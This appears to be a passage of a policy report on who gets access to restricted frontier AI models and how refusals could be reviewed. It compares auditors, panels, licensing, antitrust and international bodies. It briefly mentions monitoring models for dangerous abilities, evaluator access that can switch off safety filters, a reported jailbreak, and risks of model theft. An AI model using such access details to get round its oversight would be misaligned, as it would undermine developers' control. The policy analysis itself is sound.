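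Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in the spring, but testing a model does not guarantee British companies access to it. After the export-control directive in June, Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of trusted countries that would get future American models. The United States Studies Centre wants something similar for Australia, which waited two months for Mythos Preview. The Centre suggests giving allies priority, or releasing the strongest models only to security agencies and vetted defenders. In return, Australia's AI Safety Institute could help test the safeguards.

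Negotiated access is quick and gives a country the best models, but the supplier's government can withdraw it. In a paper not yet peer-reviewed, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts. This makes sense because a contract with Anthropic could not have prevented an order from Washington. They also recommend running leading models on computers inside the country to protect against a foreign "kill switch". But the developer would then have to let its weights leave its own data centres, which gives thieves more places to steal them from.

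Building domestic capacity is slower and more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski consider it almost impossible for Britain to compete with the United States and China in training leading models, and they would invest mainly in skilled people. Open-weight models offer a partial fallback. But many of the strongest are Chinese, and if the US government restricted them and asked its allies to do the same, it would control both the main supply of models and the substitute.

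This choice is harder for middle-income countries. A country without a testing institute or an alliance with the United States has less to bargain with, and training a leading model would use up money it needs elsewhere. India has pursued both options, with access to Mythos and large investments in its own AI. Smaller countries could negotiate as a group, perhaps through a regional agency like ENISA, and ask for help with shared systems such as DHIS2.

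A country can start with ordinary precautions. The documented attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They argue that for a country with limited resources, fixing these weaknesses currently buys more protection per pound than training an advanced model.

### Measuring whether the benefit spreads

Developers usually report the number of organisations with access and the number of flaws found. To learn whether outsiders benefit, someone has to measure how long it takes for protection to reach outsiders, such as a small hospital, after the first user has it.

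Suppose a Glasswing partner repairs its own copy of an image library. The library's maintainers release a fix 60 days later, a hospital's software supplier takes another 30 days to adopt it, and the hospital takes another 50 to install the update. The hospital is protected 140 days after the partner. Giving the hospital access to the model would not shorten the first 90 days, but paying someone to help the maintainers might.

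Tuskira estimates that companies take three to five months to put a repair into use after a private report of a flaw. Small hospitals may well take longer, and an average can hide their delays. If 90 large hospitals install a repair in 10 days and 10 small ones take 200, the average is 29 days and the median is 10. Health authorities should also publish the delay for the slowest tenth of hospitals.

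Other measures would help to explain the delay, though each can mislead.

| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of confirmed flaws repaired | Whether maintainers can keep up | Rises if a programme reports only easy flaws |
| Share of repairs in every supported version | Whether fixes reach the software that people run | Ignores old versions that hospitals still use |
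| Paid hours for checking and repair | Whether support reaches the people doing the work | Counts time, whatever its quality |
| Delay in access, by country and income | Whether poorer countries wait longer | Misses protection that arrives through shared software |

A health authority could track how quickly hospitals install important repairs without asking them to publish their weaknesses. It could check when each hospital in a random sample installed twenty such repairs, then publish only the combined results. If small hospitals continued to take just as long to install repairs while the number of approved users grew, the programme would be spreading access faster than protection.

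## Who could hold access decisions to account?

A health authority can show that small hospitals wait longest for protection, but it cannot make a developer give any of them early access. Under Bovens's test of accountability, somebody would need the power to question a refusal, judge it and change it. Five kinds of institution might have that power: the developer's own board with an outside auditor, an independent panel, a public licensing office, the competition courts, and an international body.

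An invented case helps to compare them. On 1 March, a network of 20 public hospitals in a middle-income country applies for access to a restricted model to look for flaws in a patient-record system its own staff wrote. The developer refuses because the network lacks multi-factor authentication. That same week, the developer gives access to a reseller of its products that also lacks multi-factor authentication. The hospitals suspect favouritism but cannot see the reseller's application.

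### The developer's board and an outside auditor

The largest American developers have already promised a version of this design. On 29 September their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator are to check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board is to receive everyone's reports.

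The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to aim to have the board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026). They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, though some experts doubted that self-policing was enough (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own examiner.

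None of the four layers concerns who may use a model. An auditor would examine the developer's refusal to give the hospitals access only if the developer counted its vetting of users among its controls. Even then, a safety auditor would have little reason to look for users the developer wrongly refused, because the auditor is looking for users it should have kept out.

If the audit did cover refusals, an auditor could find a pattern of unfairness by reading a small sample of files. Suppose a developer refused 300 applicants, 30 of them wrongly. An auditor who read 30 files at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one wrongful refusal, but only a 10% chance of reading the hospitals' file. An audit can therefore show that a procedure is bad without helping a particular applicant.

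The board could help, since directors can order managers to admit the hospitals. But directors answer to the company's owners, for whom the reseller is worth more than the hospitals. Directors may also find it hard to overrule a powerful chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, after employees and investors protested, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

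### Evaluators inside the company

In September Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began in October with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly, but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices.

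Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is hard to reconcile with that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

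OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a six-person Apollo team will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge.

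These evaluators mainly examine whether models could act against their developers' intentions, which has little to do with the hospitals' complaint. METR is free to report on Anthropic's practices, which might include how Anthropic chooses users. But METR cannot see customer data, and if that rule covers applicants' files, METR could not compare a refused hospital with an admitted reseller.

State laws do no more to hold access decisions to account. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions an Illinois law that requires safety audits and new California laws (SB 813 and AB 1405) that create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's principles, including independent evaluation.

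| Current step | What it adds | Does it reach access decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Only if a company treats its vetting of users as a control |
| METR at Anthropic | Published findings on risks, incidents and practices | Perhaps the general practice, but customer data are off limits |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Tests of alignment and safeguards during training and internal use | No |
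| Illinois's audit law | Mandatory safety audits | At most, where vetting affects safety |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A process for validating auditors | No, they concern who may audit |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published conditions of use | The general conditions, but not individual refusals |

### What a reviewer needs to see

Anyone reviewing a refusal of access needs to know how dangerous the model is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

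| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| 1: black box | Question it, including versions without safety training, and switch off its filters | Standing instructions, dangerous topics in the training data, and safeguards |
| 2: grey box | Retrain it on their own data and see how likely it thought each word of its answer was | Detailed methods behind the company's own tests |
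| 3: white box | Read and alter its internal calculations | Full test reports and a breakdown of the training data |

An evaluator at the first level can miss an ability that the model has but does not readily show. Retraining the model may reveal it. Giving evaluators deeper access and more time can also correct overestimates of the danger, which would needlessly keep the hospitals from using the model.

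At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no public evidence that any outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. They thought companies could already offer the second level of access safely.

Evaluators are themselves a security risk, since a dishonest one could use an unprotected model to plan a cyberattack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out seven such risks, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the work is finished. It rates the severity of each risk for each type of access and assigns countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. The framework, which Google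 supported and 39 experts helped to shape, should make it harder for a developer to refuse access by citing vague security concerns. But it does not define how much access is sufficient, so a developer could follow it and still give evaluators too little.

A reviewer must also find out whether the developer treated applicants alike, and the three levels are not designed for this. Even a white-box evaluator, who can inspect the model's calculations, has no right to see the reseller's application. The reviewer needs both applications, the developer's reasons and its contract with the reseller. These documents are far less dangerous than the model because they can't be used to attack a hospital. Security is therefore a weak excuse for withholding them from a reviewer who has promised confidentiality.

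When models are tested also matters. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who left in 2023, would assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of treating public release as the main safety checkpoint. She told Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that commercial incentives to launch quickly could lead companies to rush any test before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a model's final version could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

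For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies released. However, the companies still decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

Regular assessment would also help refused applicants. A reviewer who already understood the model could judge the developer's safety reason in days, instead of starting a month of tests when the hospitals complained. But if assessments were quarterly, a company that finished a model just after one could use it for almost three months before the next.

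### An independent access panel

The US government faces a similar choice whenever one of its agencies discovers a flaw in widely used software. The agency can tell the manufacturer, which makes everyone who uses the software safer, or keep the flaw secret so that American spies can use it. Agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in 2017.

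The agency that knows of the flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five business days to respond. If they disagree, they have another seven business days to try to reach a consensus before the case goes to a board that meets monthly. The board includes the Commerce and Treasury departments as well as the CIA and the Defense Department, so officials who want to protect American business debate those who want to use the flaw for spying. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reconsiders it every year.

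An access panel could have the same deadlines, opposing interests and yearly reconsideration. Its members might include a security specialist, somebody who runs hospital computers and a retired judge. They would read both applications in confidence, question the developer and have the power to overturn its decision. A company can bind itself in this way, as Meta did when it promised to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts on its social networks. Meta pays for the board through a trust.

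The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is a poor model in other respects. The NSA runs the secretariat although it has an interest in the outcome, foreign users have no representative, and flaws that the government obtained under confidentiality agreements can be excluded from review. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 but did not publish how many it had kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often it chooses spying over protection.

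A voluntary panel also depends on the developer, which could choose sympathetic members, refuse to renew the panel's funding, or withdraw after a ruling it disliked. A panel shared by several developers would be harder for any one of them to control, but it could raise problems under competition law. Crowell & Moring warns that even the Accord's plan for companies to meet and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A hospital denied access by every developer at once might well call the shared refusal a boycott. Legislation could remove the antitrust risk and stop developers from leaving the panel.

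### A licence with an appeal

American law already restricts access to pathogens and toxins that could cause great harm, and these are at least as dangerous as an AI model. Congress strengthened the controls after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run what is now called the Federal Select Agent Program.

A laboratory must register before it may hold a listed pathogen. It must name a responsible official, write plans for safety, security and emergencies, and submit to inspections. The FBI checks the people who will have access. Registration lasts at most three years. The laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately, and it needs approval before it receives a pathogen from another laboratory. A laboratory that is refused registration has 30 days to appeal in writing, and a person who fails the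 security check has 180 days.

The programme publishes its criteria as regulations, while the law protects information that would identify which laboratory holds which pathogen. Officials have run the programme this way, with public rules and largely confidential recipients, for more than twenty years.

It has also failed badly at times. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for years, believing it was dead. Two years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the programme was not fully independent, because the agencies that ran it also ran some of the laboratories it oversaw.

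A public office could license users of dangerous models in much the same way. The hospitals and the reseller would have to meet the same published criteria, and the office would have no products to sell. But a licence would only permit access, just as registration allows a laboratory to hold anthrax without obliging anyone to supply it. If Congress copied the programme exactly, the developer could still turn away licensed hospitals. The law would need to add a duty to serve licensed applicants on published terms, and developers would probably fight that duty hardest.

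Many licensing proposals would not help the hospitals, because they apply to developers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recommends licensing the largest training runs and letting regulators pause a release until they have tested the model. It points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act give officials no power to halt a release. Such a power may be very valuable, but it can only deny access. Caution is the easy choice for an official with no other power, who gets blamed when an attacker misuses a model but hears little about the hospital that went without.

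Toner wants "a technically capable government agency" that works closely with companies on testing and risk, combined with outside audits and legal liability. Such an agency would need far more money than the $10 million that the American testing centre has, and working closely with developers would put it at risk of being captured by them. A formal procedure would still be better than relying on personal connections to officials, which a hospital network abroad lacks. Amazon, for example, raised concerns about a jailbreak with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios.

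### Competition law

Under the essential facilities doctrine, courts can sometimes make a monopolist that controls something its competitors cannot do without let them use it on reasonable terms. The idea goes back to 1912, when the US Supreme Court required a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis to admit their rivals.

In 1983 a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to AT&T, which had refused to connect its rival MCI to local telephone networks. The court asked for proof of four things:

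1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denied the competitor the use of it.
4. Sharing it was feasible.

The hospitals would fail this test because they do not compete with the developer. A security company that sells a rival scanning service has a better case, but it would have to show that no other model could do the job. That would be difficult because other capable models follow within weeks or months. The developer could also argue that sharing a dangerous model is not feasible.

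The doctrine is weak in American courts even when a competitor invokes it. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court noted that it had never recognised the doctrine and declined either to adopt or to reject it. The court worried that forced sharing discourages investment and requires judges to set prices and terms, which they do badly. It had ruled against a refusal to deal in 1985, when a ski company in Aspen ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller rival, but in *Trinko* it placed that case at or near the limit of antitrust liability. A developer that never gave the applicant access has a stronger defence than the ski company had.

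Other countries go further. South Africa expressly forbids a dominant company from refusing a competitor access to an essential facility when providing it is economically feasible. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that Google might have to let another company's app work with Android Auto, its system for cars, even if the app could survive without that access. Both rules protect businesses that want to compete, so the hospitals would still struggle to use them.

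Competition law is most useful for obtaining information. If a case survives the early attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiff can demand internal emails and contracts, which might show whether managers gave the reseller access because of its sales. A judge is also more independent than any auditor the developer chose. But a contested case can easily take several years, and the hospitals need to find the flaws in their records system this year.

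### An international body

The developer's home government may itself block access, as it did in June when the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's models. A panel set up by the developer could not overrule that order, and a US licensing office would have to obey it. Only other governments could object on the hospitals' behalf.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it can report a state to the UN Security Council. It also helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Both kinds of work require the consent of governments, which decide what inspectors may see.

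The IAEA's fuel reserve in Kazakhstan is closer to what the hospitals need. It holds low-enriched uranium for member states that cannot buy reactor fuel because of a political disruption. To use the reserve, a state must meet published conditions, including an agreement to accept inspections, and pay for what it takes. A supplier's government therefore has less to gain from cutting a country off.

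An international AI body could similarly run a capable model itself and scan software on hospitals' behalf. As with Claude Security, the hospitals would get only the results, so the developer's worry about the hospitals' security would matter much less. The body would need either the developer's cooperation and permission from the developer's government, or an open-weight model that is good enough.

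The main weakness of this design is that it takes too long to set up. A private foundation offered money for the fuel reserve in 2006, the agency's board approved it in 2010, and the uranium arrived in 2019. AI models change far too quickly to wait thirteen years for a similar body. An existing organisation, such as the network of national AI safety institutes, might start sooner, but the network exists to support testing and cannot give developers orders.

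### The hospitals' refusal under each design

The table compares the five designs, assuming that the law gives each one a reasonable chance to work.

| Design | Powers | Information | Independence | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board and auditor | Board can order access; auditor can only report | Potentially every company record | Low, since the company chooses the auditor | Nobody looks for wrongful refusals |
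| Access panel | Can overturn refusals and approvals | Both applications and the commercial contract | Depends on who appoints and pays the members | The developer withdraws |
| Statutory licence | Can approve, inspect, fine and revoke | Whatever the law allows officials to demand | Good towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Excessive caution, or a licence that nobody must honour |
| Competition law | Can order fair terms or damages | Internal documents, if the case proceeds | High | The court finds that the applicant is not a competitor |
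| International body | Can publish findings, persuade and perhaps run a service | What governments agree to share | Good towards any one company, weak towards powerful states | The developer's government refuses |

The hospitals' experience would differ greatly. The times below are estimates. The board's time assumes a review every January, and the panel's uses the deadlines of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

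| Design | Who must explain the refusal? | Who can reverse it? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and auditor | Managers, to the board; nobody owes the hospitals an answer | The board | Up to 11 months |
| Access panel | The developer, to the panel, which then gives the hospitals its reasons | The panel | About seven weeks at most |
| Statutory licence | The licensing office, to the hospitals | The office on appeal, then a court | Several months, or more than a year with a court case |
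| Competition law | The developer, to a judge | The court, if it accepts the case | Several years |
| International body | The developer's government, to the hospitals' government | The developer or its government | Months for a reply, with no guarantee of a decision |

The panel is the fastest option and the only one that would naturally compare the two applications, but it might not admit the hospitals. If multi-factor authentication is a sensible requirement, the developer was right to refuse the hospitals and wrong to admit the reseller. The panel should then suspend the reseller until it meets the requirement, and tell the hospitals they can have access as soon as they meet it too. To do this, the panel needs power over approvals as well as refusals.

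The panel could also ask for a less risky alternative while the hospitals improve their security. The developer might scan the hospitals' software and send them the results, or let a national cybersecurity agency do so. Seven weeks is too long for a hospital under attack, so the panel would need one member on call who could order this help within a day.

A licensing law would give the hospitals the most secure right, but only if it covered foreign applicants. The select agent programme registers laboratories in the United States, so a law that copied it would leave the hospitals with nobody to appeal to. Legislators could instead accept a certificate from a trusted agency in the hospitals' country and give the panel legal authority to hear the first appeal. The hospitals would then have an answer in weeks, and the developer could not avoid the ruling by leaving the scheme. The US government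 could still exclude foreign applicants on national security grounds, but it would have to do so openly and in its own name.
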